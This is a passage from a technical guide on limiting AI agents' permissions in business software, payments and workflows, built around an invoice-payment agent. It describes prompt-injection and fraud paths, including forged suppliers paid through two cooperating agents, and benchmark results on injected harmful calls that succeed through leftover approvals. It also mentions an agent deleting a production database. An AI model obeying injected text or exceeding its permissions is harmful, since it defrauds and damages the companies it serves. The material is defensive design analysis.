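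The dedicated account brings back the problem of the leaked redundancy memo. Obsidian Security's *Securing Salesforce Agentforce* (2026) describes the most serious risk as an agent that can read all sales opportunities and takes questions from employees who can't. Obsidian sells security software for such systems, so it has an interest in the warning, but the risk follows directly from how such accounts work.

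Administrators sometimes have to add the user's limits themselves. In the beta product Agentforce Coworker, they can create four policies that deny access to other users' stored search queries and record views. Salesforce's *Set Object and Record Access Policies for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* presents this as a separate setup task, and forgetting a policy leaves a gap in these restrictions.

Another Salesforce agent can change the access rules. In a Salesforce training exercise, the Setup agent configures object permissions, field permissions, organisation-wide defaults and sharing rules through conversation. It also drafts a new user account, which the administrator reviews and confirms. An agent with these powers shouldn't also read customer e-mails, because an instruction hidden in one could lead it to propose a change to everyone's access.

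Microsoft offers a similar arrangement for Dataverse, the data store behind its CRM applications. Microsoft's *Secured and Governed your AI Agents* (2026) describes a sales agent with its own account and role. The role lets the agent read and update eligible leads and record its contacts with them, but excludes unrelated tables and sensitive fields. The feature entered public preview in August 2026. Microsoft recommends testing operations that should fail as well as those that should work, which is good advice for any of these systems.

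### Read-only roles, views and row-level security

A database enforces permissions on tables, columns and rows, and has no information about the business process unless someone builds it in. The simplest restriction is a read-only role, which would prevent a deletion like the one in 2025, when a coding agent on the Replit platform wiped a customer's production database. But a role that can read every table can still reveal suppliers' bank details and employees' salaries.

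A view narrows what the agent can read. It is a stored query that users can treat like a table, and the administrator chooses its columns and rows. For the invoice agent, it might look like this:

```sql
CREATE VIEW open_invoices AS
  SELECT invoice_no, supplier_no, open_balance
  FROM invoices
  WHERE status = 'matched' AND company = 'DE01';

GRANT SELECT ON open_invoices TO invoice_agent;
```

The agent's account has no rights to the `invoices` table itself, so it can't read the columns that the view leaves out. If an administrator later grants the account access to the full table, perhaps to fix an urgent report, the view no longer restricts what the agent can read.

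Row-level security attaches the condition to the table. The database then adds `company = 'DE01'` to every query the account makes, including queries nobody anticipated. The row policies in Dynamics 365 work on the same principle. The condition can also refer to the current user, so that each clerk gets only the invoices assigned to them.

That kind of condition fails if all users share one database login. *Identity and permissions*, from the data catalogue vendor Alation, explains that a data warehouse enforces the permissions of whichever credential runs the query. An agent might identify the clerk at login but query the warehouse through a shared account, where the clerk's limits no longer apply.

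### Fixed queries and free SQL

The company also has to decide whether the model may write its own queries. With a fixed, parameterised query, a developer writes the statement in advance and the model supplies only the values:

```sql
SELECT invoice_no, open_balance
FROM open_invoices
WHERE supplier_no = $1;
```

To look up supplier 1047, the model provides the number 1047. The database treats this input as a value even if it contains SQL commands, so injected text can select a different supplier but can't reach another table.

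With free SQL, the model writes the whole statement, which is useful for analysts because developers can't predict their questions. A permission layer would have to interpret each statement to work out what it reads, and a harmless-looking query may combine several tables, so the database's own permissions become the main protection. The company also needs limits on rows and running time, because even a permitted query could return a million rows or occupy the server for an hour.

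Products are moving towards giving agents more freedom in how they query data. From version 10.0.48 of the finance and operations apps, Microsoft's ERP server replaces its earlier tool for finding records with one that uses SQL. The agent's security role still applies, but a broad role is now riskier because the model can search everything the role covers with fewer calls. The invoice agent runs the same few lookups all day, so fixed queries would be enough.

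### The invoice agent's permissions

Suppose the invoice company uses Dynamics 365 for finance, Salesforce for customer and supplier contacts, and a separate reporting database. The agent's permissions could then look like this:

| System | Access | What it covers | Setting that enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Read | Invoices, purchase orders and supplier records of one subsidiary | Read privileges in the agent's role, which applies to that legal entity only |
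| ERP | Write | Invoice matching and payment preparation in the current period | Privileges for these two tasks, with changes limited to the current period |
| ERP | Never | Creating a supplier or changing a bank account | No such privilege in the role; a segregation rule for roles that would add the duty |
| ERP | Never | Changing users, roles or segregation rules | No administrator role; the MCP server excludes these forms |
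| CRM | Read | Names and e-mail addresses of supplier contacts | Read permission for contacts, sharing rules and field-level security |
| CRM | Write | Nothing | No create, edit or delete permission for any object |
| CRM | Never | Reading sales opportunities | No permission for that object |
| Reporting database | Read | Three columns about open invoices | `SELECT` right on one view |
| Reporting database | Write | Nothing | No `INSERT`, `UPDATE` or `DELETE` rights |
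| Reporting database | Never | Reading salaries or running its own SQL | No rights to other tables; the tool accepts only fixed queries |

The limits of €5,000 per payment and €20,000 per day are missing because the company controls amounts in its payment and workflow systems.

Most of the "never" rows rely on the agent not having a permission. An agent with several roles has the permissions of all of them, so an administrator who gives it a second role for some other job may remove a prohibition without noticing. The segregation rule instead makes the system report certain combinations of duties as a conflict.

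### Creating a supplier and paying it

Segregation of duties is the accounting rule that no single person or program may complete a risky transaction alone. An employee who can both create suppliers and pay them could invent a company, enter their own bank account and pay its invoices. If two people hold these duties, the fraud works only if the second person cooperates or overlooks something.

The standard roles in Dynamics 365 separate maintaining supplier records, confirming the receipt of goods and paying suppliers. Microsoft describes a form where administrators can add their own rules by entering two duties that the same user or role shouldn't hold, the severity of the risk and any measures that reduce it. If a later role assignment breaks a rule, the system logs the conflict and an administrator has to allow or deny the assignment.

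Creating a rule doesn't check existing roles and assignments. Dynamics Communities' *Segregation of Duties Reporting in Dynamics Finance & Operations* describes two checks that administrators have to run separately, one for roles that contain both duties and one for users whose combined roles contain them. If the invoice agent received a broad role during a pilot, the new rule would have no effect on it until somebody ran these checks.

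The checks are also technically weak because they compare the names of duties, not the access behind them, according to 365 Community's *D365FO Security Myth*, a practitioner's post. The practitioner removed every privilege from the duties "Maintain vendor master" and "Maintain vendor payments", so neither had any effect, but the checks still reported a conflict for a user who held both.

A false alarm like this only wastes time, but the same method could also miss a real conflict. Administrators can attach privileges to a role without using a duty. If they gave an agent's role the separate privileges to create suppliers and to pay them, comparing duty names would not detect the conflict. A company can check whether its analysis detects the conflict by creating such a role in a test system and running the analysis there.

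### How two agents complete the pair

Suppose the company adds a supplier agent, which reads registration forms and creates supplier records but can't make payments. The invoice agent can make payments but can't create suppliers. The built-in checks find no conflict because they examine one role or user at a time, and neither account breaks the segregation rule on its own.

Suppose the company also accepts small invoices for services without a purchase order and treats them as matched once the supplier is on record. An attacker could then proceed as follows:

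1. The attacker sends a registration form for an invented consultancy, with a real bank account.
2. The supplier agent creates the supplier, as its role allows.
3. The attacker sends an invoice for €4,200.
4. The invoice agent finds the supplier and compares the account on the invoice with the account on record. They are the same, so it makes the payment.

The payment even passes the earlier rule for `create_payment`, because that rule depends on the supplier's record being correct, and here the record contains details that the attacker supplied. If two employees had done this work, the one making the payment might have wondered why nobody had heard of the consultancy, but the invoice agent accepts the supplier agent's record as fact.

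An employee could use the same gap. If both agents run under their own accounts, a clerk who is only allowed to make payments could ask one agent to create a supplier and the other to pay it. The intersection rule would stop this, because the supplier agent couldn't create a supplier for a clerk who lacks that right. The rule wouldn't stop the outside attacker if each agent ran for a different, properly authorized employee.

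Blocked supplier records in Business Central interrupt the sequence at step 2, as long as the right person removes the block. According to the Payables Agent's documentation, the supervisor who told the agent to create a supplier can also unblock it so the agent can continue with the invoice. If the supervisor's permissions include unblocking, one person can both have a supplier created and unblock it. The company should reserve unblocking for someone who neither requested the supplier nor handles its invoices, and who checks the supplier by phoning a number from an independent source.

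### Detecting risky combinations before agents run

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations at design time. Least privilege considers what one account can access. Least autonomy, as Parisel defines it, also considers what the account's permissions make possible together with those of other agents it can influence. The method uses the following steps:

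1. The company arranges its resources in a tree, such as Finance, then Treasury, then wire transfers, and labels how sensitive they are.
2. It lists what each agent may read and write.
3. Software looks for places where two agents "meet". Agent U meets agent V if U can write to a resource that V can read. Agents that can send each other messages also meet, in both directions.
4. For each meeting, the software calculates how far apart the two agents' permissions are in the tree. If the distance reaches a threshold θ, it draws an arrow from U to V.
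5. It compares the arrows, including chains of several arrows, with a list of gates. A gate is a statement by the company that authority over one resource can open access to another.

The distance between two actions a and b on different resources is

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here, D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Resources in distant parts of the company share only a branch near the top of the tree, so D is small and the distance is large. The software uses the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. If the agents can message each other, the software includes all of their actions in this comparison.

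The method reports a problem in three situations. In the first, an agent influences another agent and also holds the authority that opens the other agent's access. The supplier agent is an example, because its records make payments possible. In the second, an agent that needs an approval can influence the agent that grants it, for example by writing the report used to make the decision. In the third, there is a connection between parts of the company that its policy keeps separate. If one agent holds both halves of a gate, the method reports this separately as a segregation problem.

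The threshold determines whether the software would catch the supplier fraud. Parisel's example uses θ = 0.21875, the distance between sensitive resources in Finance and Engineering. If the supplier agent and the invoice agent work only with finance records, the greatest possible distance in the same tree is 2 × 1/32, or 0.0625. That is below the threshold, so the software would draw no arrow and report nothing, even if the company had listed the gate between supplier records and payments. In Parisel's example, two agents that meet within one finance unit also receive no arrow in one direction, because their distance is about 0.014.

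A lower threshold would include the pair, but it would also add arrows between many other agents in the same department. Parisel leaves the choice to the company's security policy. A threshold based on distance seems a poor fit for segregation of duties, because the most important accounting conflicts are often within one department.

Parisel demonstrates the method only on an invented company with 18 resources, ten agents and two gates, where it finds the two risky pairs built into the example. This confirms that the definitions work as intended, but it can't show how many false alarms the method would produce in an ERP system with hundreds of roles. Parisel lists the method's precision as a question for future work.

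The model also leaves out time, conditional approvals and financial loss. It would treat a supplier record that stays blocked until somebody phones the supplier the same as one that is usable immediately. It relies on the company to list the gates correctly, so it can trace an unexpected path between two agents but can't detect a conflict that nobody has described.

A company can make a cruder check using its existing segregation-of-duties rules, which list pairs of duties that one user shouldn't hold. For each pair, the company can look for one agent that has the first duty and another that has the second and relies on the first agent's records. This search would find the supplier agent and the invoice agent, however close together their permissions are in the company's structure.

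## How are permissions scoped in payment and workflow systems?

The invoice agent's ERP role lets it prepare payments but doesn't cap their amount. The company can build a cap into the payment credential, keep a running total of the day's payments, and have a workflow send unusual payments to a person.

### Payment credentials with built-in limits

A restricted payment credential works only under conditions that the payment provider checks, whereas an ordinary card number works at any shop that accepts the card, for any amount up to the card's limit. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes one such credential, the shared payment token, which is in private preview. The token refers to a payment method stored in the agent's Stripe account and never reveals the card number to the seller. The agent can restrict the token to one seller and one currency, set a maximum amount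 and an expiry time, and revoke it at any point.

For the €4,200 invoice, the token could specify supplier 1047, payment in euros, a maximum of €4,200 and expiry this evening. The maximum applies to the total the seller collects with the token, and Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* lists a field for the amount already collected. A second payment of €4,200 would therefore fail even without a separate limit on the number of payments.

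Stripe enforces these limits, so other software doesn't have to. For example, the invoicing system Lago tries to collect the money without checking the token first, according to its documentation, and Stripe rejects the payment if the token has expired or reached its maximum.

But the agent sets the limits, so they mainly protect the buyer against the seller or a thief who copies the token. A misled agent could still create a narrowly restricted token for the wrong recipient unless the host program takes the seller and the amount from the ERP record.

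Including a task description in a payment request doesn't limit the payment to that task. Meow's *Create Payment Token* documents a service that issues Stripe tokens and accepts a merchant name, an amount and a description of the task. Its sample response lists the amount and expiry as usage limits, but the task description only as metadata. The description may be useful to an auditor, but the payment provider has no rule to apply to it.

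### One purchase through the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) requires the user to approve the limits before the agent can spend. Google announced this open protocol in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a signed authorization a mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

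A mandate is open while it contains only limits and closed once it refers to a particular purchase. If the user is present, they can approve the closed mandates directly. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also includes sample data for a user who leaves the agent to buy a pair of limited-edition trainers:

1. The shopping agent drafts the open mandates. They allow one pair of these trainers from one merchant, for at most $200, within one hour.
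2. A trusted surface displays the limits, asks the user to authenticate, for example with a fingerprint, and signs the mandates. This is a screen run by ordinary software, because AP2 forbids a language model in this role. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The user leaves. The agent finds the trainers for $199, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the item and the price.
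4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters them.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment with the user's limits and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant compares the purchase with the checkout mandate and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout.
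7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

AP2 requires conventional software to make all of these checks. It assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. If the agent tried to buy trainers for $240, the credential provider would refuse to issue the token, whatever the reason for the attempt.

### What the signature proves

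The signatures let the merchant and the credential provider confirm that nobody has changed the limits, that the agent named in them made the purchase, and that the purchase is within them. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can show what the user approved and what each party received. AP2 leaves the rules for settling disputes to others.

A signed mandate proves only that the user consented to the limits on the screen, although AP2 describes it as proof of the user's intent. The shopping agent writes those limits after interpreting the user's request, and AP2 doesn't specify how. If the user wanted the men's version of a product but approved a mandate for the women's, every signature would still be valid. An injected instruction could also lead the agent to choose a poor product within those limits.

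If a merchant trusts the company that provides the agent, AP2 lets that company sign with its own key instead of the user's, after obtaining the user's consent. The merchant then relies on the company's honesty and software. AP2 requires the company to keep the signing key inaccessible to the agent, since an agent with the key could approve its own purchases.

Preventing double payment also depends partly on the agent's software, which must not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate unless it has received a receipt rejecting the first. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but the protocol doesn't require them to. AP2 suggests putting the agent's key behind a tool whose conventional code checks each mandate before signing it. Without this check, a misled agent could sign two purchases within seconds.

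### Using mandates for supplier invoices

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits that an open mandate can contain. They cover more than those of a Stripe token:

| Limit | AP2 payment mandate | Stripe shared payment token |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | A list of permitted merchants | One seller |
| Amount | A range for each payment | A maximum for everything the seller collects |
| Currency | Part of the amount range | One currency |
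| Time | Expiry, and a range of payment dates | Expiry |
| Number of uses | A frequency and a maximum number | No separate limit among those documented |
| Total | A budget for repeated payments | The same maximum as above |

AP2 identifies a payee by an ID, a name and, optionally, a website, but not by a bank account. A payee limit alone therefore wouldn't stop the agent from sending supplier 1047's payment to an account printed on a forged invoice. The company could define an extra limit for the account, but every party that checks the mandate would have to support it. AP2 requires any party that doesn't recognize a limit to treat it as a failed check, which is safe but would block the payment.

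AP2's first version was designed for payment methods such as cards, where the merchant collects the money. Support for bank transfers is planned. For now, a company that pays suppliers by bank transfer will benefit more from the account and balance checks in its ERP system.

Mastercard has a scheme for agents that buy on behalf of businesses. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services. The business gives its agent a credential and sets what it may buy and how much it may spend, and the scheme enforces these limits when the agent pays. Merchants can also identify the business behind the agent. This is close to what the invoice company needs, although buying a digital service is simpler than paying an invoice that has to match a purchase order.

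Mastercard also offers Verifiable Intent, a specification for recording what a consumer authorized. According to an IETF draft by Borthwick, the specification's limits cover merchants, items, payees, amounts, budgets and repeated payments, much like those in AP2.

Merchants, card issuers and networks don't yet routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Without that information, an issuer can't check a charge against the user's limits. EMVCo, the technical body behind the card specifications, has published a draft framework for sharing this information and asked for comments.

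The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up* reports that the three companies began a joint framework in September 2026 for recognising trusted agents across payment systems. Each company keeps its own approval and risk rules. Recognising an agent helps a payment provider reject impostors but doesn't determine how much the agent may pay.

### The fifth payment of the day

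To enforce the €20,000 daily limit, the permission layer needs a running total from outside the model. Suppose five matched invoices for €4,200 each arrive on the same day:

| Payment | Amount | Within €5,000? | Total for the day | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €4,200 | Yes | €4,200 | Allow |
| 2 | €4,200 | Yes | €8,400 | Allow |
| 3 | €4,200 | Yes | €12,600 | Allow |
| 4 | €4,200 | Yes | €16,800 | Allow |
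| 5 | €4,200 | Yes | €21,000 | Refuse |

Surapani and colleagues identify aggregation bounds, their term for limits on the combined effect of many calls, as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

To enforce a budget limit in AP2, whoever checks it must add the requested amount to all earlier payments under the same open mandate. The signed mandate contains the maximum but not the current total, because the user signs it before the agent spends anything. Farigate sells a product that checks AP2 mandates, but its documentation says the product only records budget and repetition limits as evidence and doesn't yet enforce them. A company could therefore pay €21,000 under a validly signed mandate with a €20,000 budget.

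The budget also applies to the whole mandate, not to each day. To set a daily limit, the company would have to issue a new mandate every morning and have it expire that night. It would also have to allow payments on demand, because the "daily" setting requires a suitable interval between payments and would block the second invoice.

Developers also need to be careful with units. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in cents, so $200 is 20000, but one of its examples uses 100.50. The budget example is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. Confusing the two units would make a limit 100 times too high or too low.

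The company also has to decide which payments count towards the same total. According to its documentation, Dakota's payment product gives each payee a separate budget unless the rule also includes an overall ceiling. An agent with a €20,000 budget for each of three suppliers could spend €60,000. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a payee to an existing rule. Separate credentials cause the same problem, since three agents that each hold a token with a €20,000 limit can also spend €60,000 in total.

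### When several agents pay at once

A running total can still fail if several agents use it at the same time. Suppose the company runs two copies of the invoice agent, and the day's payments have reached €12,600:

1. Agent A's permission check reads the total, €12,600.
2. Agent B's check reads the same total a moment later.
3. A's check adds €4,200, gets €16,800 and allows the payment.
4. B's check does the same calculation and also allows the payment.
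5. Both checks save €16,800 as the new total, although the company has now paid €21,000.

The limit has failed, and the saved total is €4,200 too low. The agents could pay out another €3,200 before the layer blocked anything, which would bring the real total to €24,200.

To prevent this, all the agents must share one counter, and the software must check and increase it in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Programmers call such a step atomic. In a database, the company could use a statement like this, in whole euros:

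```sql
UPDATE daily_total
SET committed = committed + 4200
WHERE day = CURRENT_DATE
  AND committed + 4200 <= 20000;
```

The database makes the second request wait until it has finished the first, then checks the condition against the new total. Agent A's request raises the total from €12,600 to €16,800. Agent B's request would raise it to €21,000, so the database changes nothing and the permission layer refuses the payment.

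The statement reserves the money before the payment. If the payment service rejects the payment, the layer can release the €4,200. If the connection breaks and the result is unknown, the layer should keep the reservation until it has checked with the payment service. Releasing it too early could let another payment through after the first had succeeded. Each payment also needs an idempotency key so that a repeated request doesn't reserve the money twice.

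A limit that resets at midnight still lets the agent pay €16,800 just before midnight and the same amount just after. The company can avoid this by counting payments over the last 24 hours instead of the calendar day. It may also want to limit the total paid to each supplier, because someone could split a purchase of €8,400 into two invoices of €4,200 to stay under the limit for a single payment.

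The counter that totals payments has to be somewhere all of them pass through. A merchant's payment processor may handle only some of the agent's purchases, in which case its total would be too low. For the invoice company, a gateway or the payment system is a better place for the counter, provided the agents have no other route to the bank account.

### The identity of a workflow run

A workflow system carries out a fixed series of steps when something happens, such as a change to a record. Suppose the invoice agent is allowed to change an invoice's status to "ready to pay", and that change starts a flow that checks the invoice and releases the payment. The agent can then trigger a payment with a request that reaches its permission layer as a harmless-looking status update.

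The identity a flow runs under determines what it can do. In ServiceNow, a widely used workflow product, a flow's designer can set it to run as the user who started it or as the system user. Other setups run the flow under its owner's account.

| The flow runs as | What the invoice agent can cause | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The user or agent that started it | Only what that account may do itself | The flow may stop halfway if the account lacks a permission |
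| The system user | Whatever steps the flow contains, even if the agent couldn't perform them | A small permission to edit a record becomes a permission to pay |
| The flow's owner | Whatever the owner may do within those steps | The log may attribute the payment to someone who wasn't involved |

Running a flow as the system user can be reasonable, since a company may want the agent to have no payment permission and let a well-designed flow make payments for it. The flow then has to check the amount, the supplier and the clerk's authority itself, because the system user's permissions won't block an improper payment. A company should treat permission to start such a flow as permission to do everything the flow does.

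A flow that starts on a schedule has no current user. If a nightly run processes invoices from several clerks, it should keep each clerk's identity with the invoice and check each clerk's permissions separately. Otherwise, it could pay an invoice that the clerk had no right to submit.

### Saved connections

Flows usually reach other systems through saved connections, each of which stores an address and a credential. A designer can therefore add a payment step without handling the bank's API key. This keeps the key away from the model and from most employees, but anyone who can start the flow can indirectly use the access the key grants.

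The right to edit the flow is more dangerous. If a connection can create payments of any amount and the flow limits them to €5,000, someone who can edit the flow can remove that limit without learning the API key. An agent that helps employees build workflows could do the same if it had permission to publish its changes.

The company can reduce this risk by using a separate connection for each purpose. The flow that reads bank statements should have a read-only connection, and the payment flow's connection should have its own limits at the bank or payment provider. The permissions to start a flow, edit it and use its connection in another flow should also be separate. If the product can't separate them, the company should assume that anyone who can edit flows can do everything the connection allows.

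### When one agent calls another

One agent may also start another, directly or through a flow. The invoice agent might call a contracts agent to check supplier 1047's prices. If the contracts agent runs under its own account, it may return parts of a contract that neither the clerk nor the invoice agent could open.

The permission layer can treat this request as a tool call. It checks whether the invoice agent may call the contracts agent, and for which function. It then passes on the clerk's identity and the limits of the current task so the systems behind the contracts agent can apply them. The contracts agent could return only "price agreed" or "price differs", which is enough for the invoice.

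Payment protocols don't yet help much with such chains. AP2's designers think one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but the current specification doesn't cover this. The company therefore has to keep the payment credential with one agent or write its own rules for passing it on. It should also make both agents use the same daily counter, since a second agent with its own €20,000 limit would double the amount at risk.

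### Approving the exact call

Some payments need a person's approval. Suppose supplier 1047 changed its bank account last week, and the company holds the first payment to any new account for approval. The finance manager is asked "Pay invoice INV-318?" and clicks "Approve". If the approval refers only to the invoice number, the agent could then change the amount or the account and still use the approval to make the payment.

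The approval should therefore apply to one exact call:

1. The permission layer holds the call and saves the tool name and all its arguments.
2. It calculates a hash of this saved call.
3. An approval page displays the supplier, bank account, amount and invoice from the saved call, together with the relevant ERP records.
4. The manager logs in and approves. The layer stores the manager's identity, the hash and an expiry time.
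5. Before it runs the call, the layer calculates the hash again and compares the two. It also repeats its ordinary checks, because the invoice's balance may have changed.
6. It marks the approval as used, in the same atomic way as it updates the daily total.

Farigate's product uses a similar check for payments. It recalculates the code for the submitted payment and rejects the payment if it differs from what the agent signed.

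The model shouldn't write the approval page, because a misled agent could describe a payment to a thief as a routine transfer to a known supplier. The manager would then approve the description without seeing the tool call. AP2 addresses this problem by banning language models from the trusted surface. The agent can still add an explanation, but the page should keep it separate from the facts and label it as the agent's own text.

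### The requester must not be the approver

Segregation of duties also applies to approvals. If a clerk asks the agent to pay an invoice, the same clerk shouldn't approve the payment. A workflow system can easily miss a violation because the agent's account submitted the request, so the submitter and approver accounts are different and the system accepts the approval.

The system has to check that the approver isn't the person who started the task. For a new bank account, it should also exclude whoever entered the account in the supplier's record. If the task began automatically, the company can assign the approval to someone who doesn't manage the agent.

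The agent must also not have access to the approver's login. An agent that runs on the finance manager's credentials could grant the approval itself, and the log would show a proper approval by the manager. Requiring a fingerprint or a separate device for each approval prevents this.

### When to ask, and what repeated prompts do

A company could require a manager to approve every payment. At 200 invoices a day and one minute each, this would take three hours and twenty minutes a day. If one invoice in 1,000 were fraudulent, the manager would see one about every five days, and it would be hard to keep checking the account numbers on every invoice.

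Approval is more useful when the person can add information that the software lacks:

| Payment | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matched invoice, familiar account, within both limits | Allow | The company's records already answer the relevant questions |
| First payment to a changed account | Hold for approval | A person can phone the supplier |
| Account that isn't on the supplier's record | Refuse | Someone should correct the record before anyone pays |
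| Payment that would exceed the daily limit | Refuse | An ordinary approval shouldn't override the limit |

Most participants in the Conleash study had used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. The study was small, relied on participants' accounts of their own past behaviour, and didn't measure how often approvers miss a fraudulent payment. But it suggests that a company can't count on people to examine each request when the software lets them turn the prompts off.

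For payments, the company can leave out the "Always Allow" button. If people always approve a recurring request, the company can write a rule for it that specifies a payee, an amount and an end date. Someone other than the person who answers the prompts should approve that rule.

Approving payments in batches also reduces the number of prompts. The manager could receive one list of twelve payments, with those to changed accounts at the top, and approve them together. The approval should include a hash of every call, so that the agent can't add a thirteenth payment. A manager can become as inattentive to a long list as to a series of prompts, so the list should leave out routine payments that the rules already cover.

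A company can measure how carefully managers review requests by occasionally adding a test request with a wrong account number and blocking its execution. If managers approve most of these tests, their approval provides little protection. The company should then send them fewer requests or have software check the account numbers.

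## What happens when a permission outlives its task?

The payment approval described above covers one exact call and stops working after use, but many permissions last longer. If a task ends and nobody withdraws the access it required, the agent keeps a stale permission, which some papers call residual or lingering authority.

Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to pay two invoices from supplier 1047, and the company gives the agent permission to make payments of up to €5,000 to that supplier.

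| Date | What happens | Payments the agent needs to make | Payments the permission allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10:00 | The clerk makes the request | €4,200 for INV-318 and €1,150 for INV-325 | Up to €5,000 each to supplier 1047 |
| 3 March, 10:05 | The agent has paid both invoices | None | The same |
| 16 March | The company stops buying from the supplier | None | The same |
| 2 April | The clerk moves to the sales department | None | The same |
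| 10 April | The company switches the agent to a new model | None | The same |

If P is the set of calls the permission allows and N(t) the set of calls the agent's current work needs at time t, the excess access is

E(t) = P ∖ N(t)

P is the same in every row, but N(t) is empty from 10:05 on the first day, so the whole permission is excess from then on. An administrator who reviews only the permission's wording in April will find the same sensible limit as in March. To notice the problem, the administrator must also know which task the permission was for and whether that task is over.

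A stale permission does no harm until someone or something uses it. The agent might use it by mistake or after reading a forged invoice, or a thief might copy the token and use it. Other checks may still prevent a loss. For example, the earlier rule for `create_payment` would refuse a payment to supplier 1047 if there were no matched invoice.

### How coding agents save an approval

The most detailed measurements come from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. They usually ask before a risky action, and many let the user give a lasting approval so they don't have to ask again. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eight such agents to find out what each saves when a user approves an action, then checked their findings against the products' own authorization software.

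Four of the eight turn an approval into a rule that permits later actions. The last column of the table shows how much access these rules had granted after 64 ordinary tasks.

| Agent | What it saves | Later actions that no longer needed approval |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The name of the command | 84% |
| Codex | The opening words of the command | 12% |
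| OpenCode | The exact command, for one project | 11% |

When a user permanently approves `chmod 644 note.txt`, a command that changes who may open one file, Gemini CLI saves a rule that allows `chmod` on any file with any settings. Goose saves an approval for the whole shell tool, which can run almost any command. Codex saves more of the command but not the project or the reason for the approval, so the rule still applies when the agent later works on something else.

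To calculate the percentages, the researchers collected approvals from harmless tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They then tested actions from other tasks:

exposure(h) = Pr(allowed after h tasks | not allowed at the start)

Goose reached 100% after one task. Gemini CLI went from 12% after one task to 44% after two. Codex and OpenCode ended up almost equal, although OpenCode saves the whole command and Codex saves only its beginning. So the exposure also depends on how closely later work resembles earlier work. The invoice agent repeats the same few operations every day, so even a narrow saved approval would match many of its later calls.

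### Attacks after harmless work

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether leftover approvals make prompt injection more successful. They ran 508 attack cases from the AgentDojo benchmark on six models. Software between the model and the tools held back any call that would change something unless an approval covered it. Calls that only read data needed no approval.

In the fresh condition, the agent had only the approvals its current task needed. In the other conditions, it also had approvals left over from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 harmless tasks. The researchers chose these tasks without checking whether the approvals would help the attack, so any that helped did so by chance.

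They split the success rate into three parts:

Pr(success) = Pr(attempt) × Pr(silent execution | attempt) × Pr(effect | silent execution)

An attempt means that the model proposes the harmful call. Silent execution means that the call goes through without a new approval. The last part is the chance that the call then achieves what the attacker wanted. These were the results after 64 earlier tasks, using approvals that cover a whole tool:

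| Model | Attempt | Silent execution | Effect | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.6% | 99.5% | 74.1% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 99.5% | 68.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.2% | 98.2% | 66.7% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4% | 100% | 74.0% | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.6% | 100% | 15.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For GPT-4.1, the calculation is 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687, or about 0.279. In the fresh condition, the model attempted the harmful call almost as often, in 36.8% of cases, but none of these attempts went through. The old approvals therefore let harmful calls go through but hardly changed the model's behaviour, which makes sense because the model never received the list of saved approvals.

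The risk grew quickly at first. The success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 was 5.3% after one earlier task and 13.6% after four, nearly half the final rate. By 64 tasks, the agent had probably used almost every tool in the benchmark. A company's agent with hundreds of tools might accumulate approvals more slowly, while one with five tools could have approval for almost all of them within a day.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest increase, 35.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 30.6 to 39.5), even though its attempt rate fell from 90.3% to 47.6% as approvals accumulated. The researchers don't draw conclusions from this drop, because a refused call appears in the conversation and can change what the model does next.

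Llama and Claude rarely attempted the harmful call (Claude tried once in 508 cases), so the open permissions made little difference for them. Of the four models with a clear increase, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-14B are small, GPT-4.1 is more than a year old, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran with its reasoning switched off. A company that uses a stronger model may therefore see fewer attempts, but the saved approvals would still allow the ones that remain.

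All the increases start from zero because the harmful action was never part of the current task and the test software treated every request for approval as refused. Real users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. If a user approved one in five of the harmful requests, about 5% of attacks on GPT-4.1 would succeed even without old approvals, and the increase would be roughly 23 points instead of 27.9. The 35.1-point figure is the effect of removing a perfectly attentive user's check, so removing an ordinary user's check would have a smaller effect.

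### How much each approval covers

A second experiment reused the 64 earlier tasks but varied how broadly the software applied each approval to later actions. With tool-level approvals, consent to one e-mail covered every later e-mail. Scope-level approvals covered a group, such as all addresses at one company. Exact-resource approvals covered only the same recipient, account or file.

| Model | Whole tool | Scope | Exact resource | Progent | PAuth | No reuse |
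|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.1% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9% | 8.8% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% | 9.6% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
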